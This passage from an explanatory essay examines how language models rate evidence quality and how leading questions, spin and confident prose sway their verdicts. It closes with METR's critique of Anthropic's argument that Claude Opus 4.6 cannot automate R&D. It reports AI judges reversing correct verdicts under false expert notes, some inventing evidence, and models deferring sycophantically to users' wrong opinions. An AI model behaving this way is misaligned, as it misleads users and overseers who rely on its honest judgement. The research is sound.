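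Rose and colleagues estimate that human reviewers agree on 16% to 81% of trials, and they cite the same experiment for the low figure. The 16% is probably a kappa mistaken for a percentage, because even people who chose among three ratings at random would agree about a third of the time.

Experts can agree much more closely when they prepare together. In a follow-up experiment, four raters worked on 16 trials about a similar topic. In a practice round, their agreement was worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.15. They then wrote guidance on how to apply RoB 2 to that topic, and their kappa rose to 0.42. Much of the disagreement was evidently about what the questions meant, and a model that hasn't seen a team's private guidance can't be expected to follow it.

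Gandhi and colleagues' study is the most useful here because it measured people and a model on the same trials. Panel members agreed with each other fairly well on the overall rating (kappa 0.56). The panel's joint rating agreed less well with the original authors' rating (0.36), and o3 agreed even less with either team (0.23 with the panel and 0.14 with the authors). With only 50 trials, however, each kappa is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, so the gap between o3 and the human teams could be much smaller or larger than measured.

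Agreement with an imperfect standard can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that there are only two possible ratings and the experts rate 80% of trials correctly.

| Model | Its own accuracy | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 80% |
| Makes as many mistakes as the experts, independently of theirs | 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes as the experts | 80% | 100% |

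A model that makes no rating errors will agree with the experts less often than one that reproduces the experts' errors. A model trained on published reviews could well learn some of those errors.

Eisele-Metzger and colleagues went back to the trials in the 18 cases where Claude 2 and Cochrane gave ratings at opposite ends of the scale. They agreed with Cochrane in six cases, chose the middle rating, "some concerns", in the other 12, and never agreed with Claude 2. Claude 2 was clearly the worse rater on these trials, but the experts also disagreed with Cochrane's published rating in two thirds of them.

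Some model errors can be identified without an expert. The number of people who finished a trial is a matter of fact, so a model that gets it wrong has made a mistake regardless of Cochrane's rating. The published ratings also contain clear errors. One of Gandhi and colleagues' 50 trials was originally rated as high risk in one domain but low risk overall, which RoB 2 does not allow.

Asking a second model may be a poor way to settle disputes, because models that judge in similar ways will confirm each other's errors. Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, had ChatGPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 160 conference abstracts that human reviewers had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the three models' agreement with one another on the overall score was 0.80, while each model's agreement with the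 human reviewers was between 0.38 and 0.55. The human reviewers also varied a good deal in how they scored, which lowers the figures for agreement between models and humans.

### Certainty across a body of studies

GRADE ratings require both calculation and judgement, and software is much better at the calculation than the judgement. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) reports a test of URSE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence, on 115 Cochrane reviews. URSE gave the same rating as the human reviewers 63.2% of the time (kappa 0.44). Huang and colleagues class URSE as a support vector machine, which is an older kind of program that sorts items into categories, not a language model.

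| Part of the rating | URSE's accuracy | Main work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 97% | Calculation: count people and compare with a threshold |
| Variation between studies | 90% | Calculation: read a standard statistic, I², and compare with a threshold |
| Quality of the review's methods | 98% | Checking the review against a list |
| Risk of bias in the studies | 73% | Judgement: decide how much the studies' faults matter |

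If the four kinds of error were independent and any one of them made the final rating wrong, URSE's accuracy would be 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.73, or about 62%, close to the 63.2% it achieved. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that judging risk of bias causes most of the errors. If URSE judged risk of bias perfectly, the product would be 86%.

Even the parts of GRADE that use numbers require judgment. The number of participants is only a rough measure of imprecision, which also depends on how large a benefit must be to count as important, as the corticosteroid trials showed. The I² statistic estimates how much of the variation between studies' results is more than chance would produce. It can be high even when every study shows a large benefit and they differ only in its size, which a reviewer may reasonably decide doesn't matter. Indirectness has no such statistic, so reviewers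 have to decide whether, for example, a trial in young men is a good guide to treating elderly women.

The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the method, is building an official tool called GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool applies written decision rules to each reason for lowering a rating. The team drew the rules from official guidance, and GRADE experts checked them. Human oversight is one of the project's founding principles, and the tool's stated purpose is to help people apply GRADE. The developers plan to add generative AI later.

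An advantage of starting with rules is that a reviewer who disagrees with a rating can find and challenge the rule that produced it. The rules still need inputs that only a person can supply, so the tool's reliability will depend on how carefully people choose those inputs and whether they question the resulting ratings.

### Checklists with yes-or-no items

Models agree most closely with experts when the task is a checklist. Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment of the methodological quality*, tested eight models on 100 systematic reviews using 27 yes-or-no items. The best was a version of GPT-3.5, by then an old model, that they had trained on 300 other hand-rated reviews. It matched the human answers 96.5% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.90.

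Items of this kind are easier because the answer is usually in the text, such as whether the reviewers searched more than one database. A model doesn't have to decide how serious a fault is, and there is no middle category. It also learns from 300 training examples how this particular team reads each item. But a checklist measures less, since a review could get a "yes" on every item and still draw a conclusion that its studies don't support.

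A yes-or-no format doesn't guarantee agreement, however. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, Dun, Couperus and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o check 110 economic studies against a 26-item reporting checklist. Two people then scored each answer, and their scores differed for 25.3% of the answers. Some items combine several requirements, such as describing a study's setting and location and giving its dates, and it isn't obvious what to answer when a study meets only some of them.

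ChatGPT's measured accuracy therefore depends on which score is used when the two people disagree. It was right 94.7% of the time using the more generous score for each answer, and about 78% using the stricter one. (Dun and colleagues give 72.3%, but that is the share of answers that earned full marks for both the verdict and its justification.) Both figures may be too high, because the human scorers saw ChatGPT's answer and its reasons before deciding, and a plausible explanation is easy to accept.

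### Drawing conclusions from the same studies

Polzak and colleagues used MedEvidence to test how well language models decide what medical evidence shows, which is the purpose of rating it. They turned each of 284 findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into a question comparing an outcome under two treatments. Each of the 24 models received the studies that the reviewers had used and answered "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

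DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Every model got the same 53 questions wrong. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they were built on, and often did worse. Larger models did better up to about 70 billion parameters, but size made little difference after that. Some of the weaker models lost many points just because they did not answer in the required format.

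The models' accuracy was lowest on questions whose correct answer was "uncertain effect". It also fell as the evidence became less certain, which Polzak and colleagues attribute to the models' lack of scepticism.

In one of their examples, a trial compared daily COVID-19 tests for pupils and staff with ten days of isolation at home. Cochrane's reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many staff results were missing and the range of plausible effects was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full report but answered "no difference". It mentioned neither problem and relied on symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections. The other 23 models also got this question wrong.

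In another example, a small trial tested methylphenidate, a stimulant, against fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. DeepSeek V3 answered that the drug reduced fatigue, because scores fell significantly in the group that took it but not in the placebo group. This is a well-known mistake, since one change can be just large enough to be significant and the other just too small, even when the two groups hardly differ. The right test compares the groups directly, and Cochrane's reviewers found no difference.

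In a third example, by contrast, DeepSeek V3 was too cautious. Two studies disagreed about whether surgical drains prevent a build-up of fluid after an operation, and the model answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had pooled the results and found no significant difference. The model lacked a way to combine the numbers, but difficulty combining studies can't be the main problem, because no model reached 60% even on questions that rested on a single study.

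The statistical evidence for a lack of scepticism is weaker than the examples. Nearly all the questions whose answer is "uncertain effect" involve low-certainty evidence, so low accuracy on those questions automatically lowers accuracy on weak evidence. To separate the effect of evidence strength from that of the correct answer, Polzak and colleagues could have compared accuracy on weak and strong evidence among questions with the same correct answer.

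They also report that DeepSeek V3 scored 92% when all the studies pointed to the correct answer and 41% when none did. But DeepSeek V3 itself decided which answer each study pointed to, by answering the question from that study alone. So the comparison mostly shows that a model that gets the right answer from each study separately also gets it from all of them together.

Two of the answers are also hard to tell apart. Polzak and colleagues made "no difference" the correct answer when a review's authors wrote that there was no significant difference, and "uncertain effect" when the authors wrote that the evidence was too uncertain to tell. Two teams of reviewers could use either phrase for the same inconclusive result. Models often confused these two answers, and some of that confusion may come from how the reviews were worded.

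DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points when a longer prompt told models to consider the quality of the evidence. But that prompt was a poor substitute for GRADE because it ranked studies mainly by type, with randomised trials above studies that follow groups of patients, and expert opinion below both. It would have given the models little reason to doubt a randomised trial with a quarter of its results missing. The models also had to write their final answers from their own summaries, which may have dropped the details they needed. It is still unclear whether a current model would be more sceptical if it worked through GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down one at a time.

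### A fair comparison with experts

To find out whether models match experts, researchers would need to compare a model with two independent teams of experts who rate the same trials from the same documents. The trials should be newer than the model and have no published ratings. Both teams and the model would receive the same written guidance for the topic, because such guidance made a big difference to the human raters.

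The researchers should also finish the prompt before anyone looks at the test trials, because otherwise they may keep adjusting it to suit those trials. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 440 tests of models from 229 studies and found that 99.8% did not report this precaution.

If $A$ and $B$ are the two teams and $M$ is the model, the result to look at is how far the model's agreement with the teams falls short of their agreement with each other:

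$$\text{shortfall} = \kappa_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\kappa_{MA} + \kappa_{MB}\right)$$

A shortfall near 0 would mean that the model agrees with the teams as well as another team would. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, the shortfall for o3 was 0.36 − ½(0.14 + 0.23), or about 0.18. Their kappas were uncertain by about 0.2 either way. Halving that uncertainty would take about 200 trials instead of 50, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of trials.

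A third group of experts should then examine every trial on which the model and the teams disagreed, along with a sample of those on which they agreed, since agreement can come from shared mistakes. This group would see the ratings and reasons rewritten in a uniform style, without knowing which came from the model.

Altered copies of some trial reports would show whether the model's ratings depend on the evidence. In one copy of the coffee trial, people could be missing because a batch of monitors was faulty, and in another because they took their monitors off when they were lying awake. The model should change its rating for missing data between the two copies and keep its ratings for the other four domains the same. For GRADE, the model could rate the corticosteroid trials twice, once with 10 lives saved per 1,000 as the smallest important benefit and once with 5. It should lower the rating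 for imprecision only when the threshold is 10.

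## How leading questions and persuasive writing shift the verdict

People who ask a model to appraise a study often have an opinion about it already, and the wording of the request can reveal that opinion. Someone holding the report of the coffee trial might ask any of these questions:

| What the asker expects | Request |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Does the evidence in this report support its conclusion? |
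| Support | This trial shows that evening coffee delays sleep, doesn't it? |
| A flaw | This trial doesn't really show that evening coffee delays sleep, does it? |

The last two are leading questions. The evidence is the same each time, so the verdict should be too. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to shift its answer towards the opinion a user expresses. Confident prose or a famous university's name on the document's first page can influence the model in a similar way.

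### Measuring the shift

To measure the effect of wording, a researcher asks each version of the question about the same document in a separate conversation. Models' verdicts also vary when the wording stays the same, so the researcher has to repeat each version several times. If a model contradicts itself on 20% of documents when the wording is identical and on 25% when the two versions lead toward opposite verdicts, the wording accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

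A shift can happen in two ways. Suppose that a model in effect scores the evidence and approves a report when the score passes a threshold. A leading question may lower the threshold, so that the model approves more reports of every kind but still scores sound ones higher. Or it may distort the scores, so that the model gets worse at telling sound reports from unsound ones, which is a loss of discrimination. Separating the two requires both sound and unsound reports and a measure that psychologists call d′ ("d-prime"):

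$$d' = z(\text{sound reports approved}) - z(\text{unsound reports approved})$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The measure assumes that the scores of sound and unsound reports both follow bell curves of equal width. The figures below are invented.

| Wording and its effect | Sound reports approved | Unsound reports approved | Balanced score | d′ |
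|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2.0 |
| Expects support; threshold falls | 98% | 52% | 73% | 2.0 |
| Expects a flaw; threshold rises | 48% | 2% | 73% | 2.0 |
| Expects support; discrimination falls | 90% | 60% | 65% | 1.0 |

The balanced score drops in all three leading versions, but d′, which measures discrimination, drops only in the last. An editor who uses the same wording for every paper can still rank them correctly if only the threshold has moved, but adjusting the threshold can't restore lost discrimination.

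### Opinions and built-in assumptions

In the largest study of opinion phrasing, *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 trivia and science questions, each with one correct answer and no accompanying document. They asked each question alone, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one, and phrased the opinions in 21 ways.

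When the prompt included no opinion, the models answered correctly about 57% of the time. The phrasing with the strongest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered accuracy to 28% when X was a wrong answer. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert had the next strongest effect, lowering accuracy to about 41%.

The result for "we" probably overstates how much models defer to users. The prompt gives the answer, X, just before asking what "we" think, so X is a correct reply to the literal question. Seo and colleagues themselves warn that the wording may turn the task into continuing a scenario.

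Opinions the user was "not very sure" about had the least influence. Among opinions attributed to someone else, those from another AI swayed the models least. Seo and colleagues suggest that models are more sceptical of other AIs, but the prompt named ChatGPT, so the result may not apply to other AIs. It made little difference whether users called themselves experts or non-experts, or added pressure such as "Do not let me down with a wrong answer."

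Following a user's opinion can also correct a model's mistakes. Averaged across topics, correct opinions fixed 52.8% of the models' wrong answers, while incorrect opinions overturned 19.5% of their correct ones. Larger models kept more of their correct answers, but they were no better at correcting their own errors when the user suggested a wrong answer.

These figures are only a rough guide to appraisal. Deferring to a user can be sensible in a quiz, because the user may know a fact that the model doesn't. In appraisal, the model can check the document to see whether its evidence supports its conclusion, so the user's opinion adds little. But models followed opinions most on the hardest questions, and appraisal is often hard. Seo and colleagues think authority mattered little partly because their questions had indisputable answers. Earlier studies with more debatable questions found stronger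 effects, and verdicts on evidence are often debatable.

A question can also contain an assumption without stating anyone's opinion. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving nine open models 594 cases from law, finance and medicine, changing the question while keeping the text the same. In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the model has to classify the problem. The researchers asked a neutral question, named the correct category ("Is this a courts question?"), or named a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?").

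The models answered 55% to 62% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the wording was neutral. The table shows their accuracy when the question named an answer.

| Model | Question names the right answer | Question names a wrong answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 |
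| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 |

The gap shrinks as models get larger in every model family, and it is small for the largest model. Frontier models may therefore be much less sensitive to this kind of wording, though the study tested none of them on these questions.

The researchers also added a premise that favoured a wrong answer while keeping the question neutral. Accuracy was then 67% to 85%, higher than for neutral questions with no premise. A misleading premise shouldn't raise accuracy, so these items may have been easier for some other reason. When the researchers combined a misleading premise with a question that named a wrong answer, accuracy fell to between 35% and 59%. The slant of the question seems to matter more than the added premise.

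Kim, Bean and colleagues emphasise a stricter score, which counts a case as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. Every model scored 0% on yes-or-no questions, and scores on multiple choice ranged from 1.4% to 35.2%. The zeros are weaker evidence of unreliability than they seem, partly because each yes-or-no case had about 63 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 4% of cases (0.95⁶³) entirely right. Some labels are also debatable, since a dispute with a shop could reasonably count as a consumer question as well as a courts question.

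### Whether evidence in view protects the verdict

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of how leading questions affect appraisal itself, and it found a modest effect. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the abstracts of the trials behind Cochrane reviews and asked about each treatment in opposed wordings, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Another model then classified each answer by whether it reported that the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, left it unchanged or had an uncertain effect.

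When the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the two answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When they asked the question in opposite wordings, the answers agreed 72.0% of the time. Changing the wording therefore added about 4 points of disagreement to the 24 found when the same question was repeated. Some of those 24 points may come from the model that classified the answers.

The gap was larger when a simulated patient pressed the point over several turns. The patient first asked how effective the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, and then concluded either that the treatment must be safe or that it must be dangerous. Agreement was 78.4% for identical conversations and 70.7% for opposed ones, a gap of nearly 8 points, compared with 3 points for single questions. The gap generally widened with each turn, though not for GPT-5.1. Technical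 and plain language produced similar gaps.

The two answers could report different outcomes and both be accurate, because "Are there scientific studies showing X is good for Y?" and the same question with "harmful" ask for different information. The agreement rates also don't show which way the wording shifted the models' answers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports that when models were given health documents, their answers matched the truth most often when the question's wording agreed with it, less often when the wording was neutral, and least often when the wording contradicted it.

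Bakke and Heggelund's *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) seems to point the other way. It studied a fact-checking system that has a model write an imaginary article about a claim, searches for real documents that resemble the article, and then gives a verdict. Llama 3.1 8B wrote supporting, refuting and balanced articles for each of 500 claims. The slant changed which documents the system retrieved, but it changed the verdicts very little. Supporting articles raised the share of claims labelled "supported" by 4 percentage points and lowered the share labelled "refuted" by the same amount. With refuting or balanced articles, no label's share moved by more than 0.8 points.

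Bakke and Heggelund describe about half of the retrieved documents as unique to each slant, based on a Jaccard similarity $J$ of 0.42 to 0.56. That measure divides the documents two searches share by all the distinct documents they found between them. If both searches return the same number of documents, the share of each search's results that also appears in the other is

$$\frac{2J}{1+J} = \frac{0.84}{1.42} \approx 59\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1.12}{1.56} \approx 72\%$$

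The searches had more than half of their results in common, which helps explain the stable verdicts. The model also refused to write some of the supporting articles, such as one for the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. It refused for 94 of the 500 claims in the supporting condition and for no more than five in any other. These refusals weakened the intended slant.

The verdicts may also be less stable than they appear, because the figures compare the totals for each type of verdict. If ten claims moved from "supported" to "refuted" and ten others moved the opposite way, the totals would not change. In the one example that Bakke and Heggelund trace in detail, a false claim about the politician Matt Gaetz, the system gave three different verdicts depending on the kind of article it started from.

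More importantly, the slant was only in the search, not in the question that produced the verdict, so the result is compatible with a strong effect of leading questions. It suggests that a system can limit the effect of a biased request by using it only to look for evidence and asking for the verdict separately.

Even a judge with decisive evidence can change its verdict when pressured directly. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, had four AI judges decide whether other AI agents had completed tasks such as repairing software or moving a database. The judges could run code and inspect the results. The researchers then added a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. False notes of this kind overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task.

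One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, but still failed the work because of the note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right conclusion and then deferred in 67% of such reversals, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 75%. The smaller open models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. A panel of three models sorted the reversals into these types, so the shares are approximate.

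A note that asserted a fault shifted Sonnet 4.6's verdict much more than one that asked it to check for the fault. Notes also had more effect when they used "definitely" rather than "might", and when they were attributed to an expert rather than another AI judge. A note that named a reviewer but asserted nothing had about as little effect as irrelevant text of the same length. On most types of task, false notes were better at making judges condemn good work than approve bad work.

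These judges were checking completed tasks, which a test or a database query can often verify. A judge appraising a document can rarely run such a check. Brown and colleagues suspect that judges are swayed more often when the work is harder to verify, though they didn't measure this. If they are right, a false note from an "expert" could distort the appraisal of a study more than it distorted these judgments.

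### Pressure from the document

Authors can also lead the reader with "spin", which in medicine means reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used favourably written abstracts from 30 cancer trials whose main results were not statistically significant. Researchers in an earlier study had rewritten each abstract without the spin. One original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as its rival and a useful additional option, and the researchers changed this to say that it was not more effective.

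Twenty-two models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. On average, they rated it 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin than when it had been rewritten without it. The difference was only 0.71 for clinicians and cancer researchers who had rated the same abstracts. The human difference is a better baseline than zero, because even a perfect reader might rate the two versions differently. Some rewritten abstracts restored unfavourable results that the originals had left out.

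Many of the models could recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly said whether an abstract contained it 97% of the time, although the average across models was 67%. Even models that were good at detecting spin were more swayed by it than human experts were, much as some models noticed a flaw in an experiment and approved it anyway. Models also repeated the spin when they summarised the abstracts for lay readers, so a second model that read only the summary would still be exposed to it.

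The effect was smaller, at 1.99 points, in a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions of these abstracts and may not have removed all the spin. All the models in both tests are now old.

Tone still affects newer models' verdicts. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (*Style over Substance?*, 2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR submissions twice, once in a confident style and once in a hedged one, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Six models then reviewed each version separately. The table shows the results for the three commercial models, counting a score above 4.5 out of 10 as acceptance.

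| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the hedged version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |

Gemini's scores varied widely when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly, so many of its verdict changes are probably noise. Claude's changes are not noise, since it scored the confident version above the hedged one seven times as often as the reverse. Claude also agreed closely with human reviewers about the original papers, so close agreement with people doesn't rule out a bias toward confident writing.

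Cautious wording lowered the scores the models gave more than confident wording raised them. All six reviewers scored the hedged papers below the originals, but only two scored the confident ones above the originals. This is partly because the rewriting changed the hedged papers much more than the confident ones. The hedged papers had 13.6 cautious expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. In separate tests that changed only selected words, adding hedges to confident papers lowered scores, while removing words that emphasise certainty had less effect.

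Preferring confident wording is a mistake in appraisal, because confident claims need more evidence. In GRADE's standard phrasing, for example, "reduces" needs more evidence than "may reduce", so an appraiser should accept the cautious version at least as readily. However, the reviewers in this study were rating papers for a conference, and they might behave differently if asked only whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

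The evidence on authors' prestige is mixed. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, under invented authors' names, and varied the university between Harvard or Stanford and two little-known public universities. The model gave the same papers lower quality scores in every field when the university was less prestigious. The effect on its recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly disappeared after correction for the number of comparisons.

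In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) found no effect of prestige on how two open models reviewed 165 ICLR papers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave average scores of 7.43 with no authors named, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones. Affiliation also didn't change how many planted errors the models found. But the models gave almost every paper between 7 and 8, including ones that human reviewers had clearly rejected, which left little room for favouritism to show in the scores.

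Labels can sway an AI judge even when they carry almost no information. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), AI judges compared pairs of answers with invented labels for their date and source. On a set of everyday questions, swapping the labels "2025" and "1950" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 percentage points towards the answer labelled as newer. Labelling an answer as an expert's also gave it an advantage over labelling it as a human's. A document that cites eminent authorities might benefit in the same way, though labels on short answers are a much cruder cue than citations in a paper.

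### Rewording the request

Neutral wording takes no extra effort and removes one source of bias. Software can enforce it by passing the model only the document and a fixed question, whatever the user typed. Neutral wording can't remove spin from the document or make the model's answers consistent. The models in the patient study gave inconsistent answers about 24% of the time even when the wording was identical.

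Some people tell the model to ignore other people's opinions. Brown and colleagues tried this and three other remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note they gave the model always contradicted its original verdict, so the note was sometimes right, and following it then corrected a mistake.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts the note overturned | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
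| Warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist that requires specific evidence | 16% | 19% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass that audits verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

The warning worked best, but mostly by making the judge follow fewer notes of any kind. The judge hardly got better at telling right notes from wrong ones. With the two columns in place of unsound and sound reports in the formula, d′ is 0.39 without the warning and 0.47 with it. Out of every 100 correct verdicts, the warning saves 13 that the note would have overturned, and out of every 100 wrong ones, it leaves 18 uncorrected that the note would have put right. It therefore helps overall if the judge would be right more than 18/(13 + 18), or 58%, of the time on its own. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it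 may work less well against subtler pressure.

A user can expose an unstable verdict by asking the model, in separate conversations, to confirm that the trial supports its conclusion and to confirm that it doesn't. If the answers conflict, the user can't put much trust in either. But most conflicts won't be due to the wording. In the patient study, opposed questions produced conflicting answers 28% of the time, and identical questions did so almost as often. Asking each version several times would show whether the wording is responsible. Averaging the answers to the two versions may not cancel the bias, because wording that pushes the model towards a failing verdict often has more effect than wording that pushes it towards approval. Even if the answers agree, the model may have made the same mistake both times.

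Asking a model for the case against a document is harder to evaluate, because the request is itself a leading question and a capable model can produce objections to any study. For example, the detailed prompt that made GPT-5 reject more false health claims told it to look for distortions, but nobody tested that prompt on claims that the studies supported. Alharbi found that telling models to cross-check figures and claims raised the share of planted errors they found from 12.1% to 22.2%, but did not try that prompt on unaltered papers, where extra objections would be false alarms.

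More specific instructions seem to reduce the effect of spin. When Yun, Zhang and colleagues had models decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the difference between their ratings of the two versions fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling models whether the abstract contained spin reduced the difference only to 1.94, so having to look for spin may help more than being told about it. On the second set of abstracts, though, telling models worked better than having them check first. Every trial in the main set had disappointing results, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction to check for spin would make models undervalue treatments that work.

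A user who wants objections can reduce the risk by separating the search for faults from the verdict. In one conversation, the model lists the strongest objections to the study and the strongest replies. In a second, it receives the document and the list, then decides which objections are real and whether any undermine the conclusion. The second prompt should present the objections as questions to check, because assertions that a fault exists shifted Sonnet 4.6's verdicts most.

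## What human reviewers find in AI safety reports

AI developers publish reports arguing that their models are safe enough to use, and outside experts have begun to review these reports. The most detailed public reviews come from METR, which judges separately whether the developer's reasoning supports a claim and whether METR agrees with the claim.

### Anthropic's argument about automated research

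Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, covers several kinds of catastrophe. One section concerns AI models that could carry out research and development (R&D) themselves. Anthropic worries that very rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries, and that models with dangerous goals could turn new technology against people. It argues that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, poses very little risk of this kind:

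1. Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields.
2. Anthropic judges this mainly from AI research, the field it knows best, which it treats as an early proxy for the others.
3. Because the model can't fully automate R&D, the risk is low for now.
4. The risk of a catastrophe is therefore very low, and would be even if every developer had similar models and practices.

Anthropic gives five pieces of evidence for the first step.

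| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the top score on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, when only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out parity with an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought it could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools |
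| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady over the past year, with low confidence |

The model had completed nearly all of the first set of research tasks and passed the limit on the second, so neither set could still show that it was too weak. The argument that it was too weak therefore relied mostly on the survey.

### A survey of sixteen people

Five of the 16 people surveyed first gave a different answer, according to the model's system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards), so "nobody" overstates how clear the result was. Three thought the model would probably reach the threshold within three months, and two thought it already had. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

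METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that staff may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation. The reviewers consider this a minor issue because the summaries Anthropic sent them showed no sign of strong pressure. But the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction, because it covered just five people and left out anyone who had answered "unlikely" after misreading the question.

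One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR privately that this person "was clearly answering something different", yet its report counted the missing answer as a "no". It would have been accurate to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

"Below 50%" was also the lowest answer the fifteen respondents could choose. If all of them had put the chance at 30%, they would have chosen "below 50%", and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold, though few people would call a 30% chance very low. METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting respondents write in any percentage.

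The wording of the staff survey was also biased towards "no". According to its title and first line, Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in the company's safety policy. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Leading questions like this also shift models' verdicts.

METR also doubts that staff can answer such questions accurately, whatever the wording. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity left it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work. It is even more sceptical of guesses about the upper limits of a model that people have hardly used. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by anything from 30% to 700%, a range that doesn't suggest precise measurement, though some of it may reflect differences between jobs.

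### The threat the argument left out

Even with a perfect survey, the argument would have been incomplete, because Anthropic gave no reason to believe that AI research would be automated before, for example, research on biological weapons. METR thinks this order is likely but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing models with human experts in several fields.

The third step leaves out the dangers of partial automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research, AI progress could still speed up enormously and lead to the same harms as full automation.

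Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, at the end of the same section, apply to models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic concludes that its models don't meet this threshold, but its argument is almost entirely about full automation. Its only evidence about dramatic acceleration was the estimate of steady progress, in which it had low confidence, and the staff's guesses about their productivity, whose median was a doubling.

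### Why METR still accepted the conclusion

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate R&D, was uncertain whether that was enough to make the risk low, and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. These ratings are consistent because METR had evidence that Anthropic's report did not contain. It had tested the model itself, and by late April the public had used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. If METR had relied on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

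This is a real example of a true conclusion with poor support, like the study of twelve friends. An auditor who knew only that no catastrophe had followed might have approved the report, and one who had nothing but the report might have thought the model more dangerous than it was. To judge both the conclusion and its support, METR needed to follow the argument, know how surveys go wrong, and have separate evidence about the model.

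The outside evidence from months of uneventful public use comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. It also reveals little about what companies do with the model internally, since a company that had automated much of its research might not announce it.

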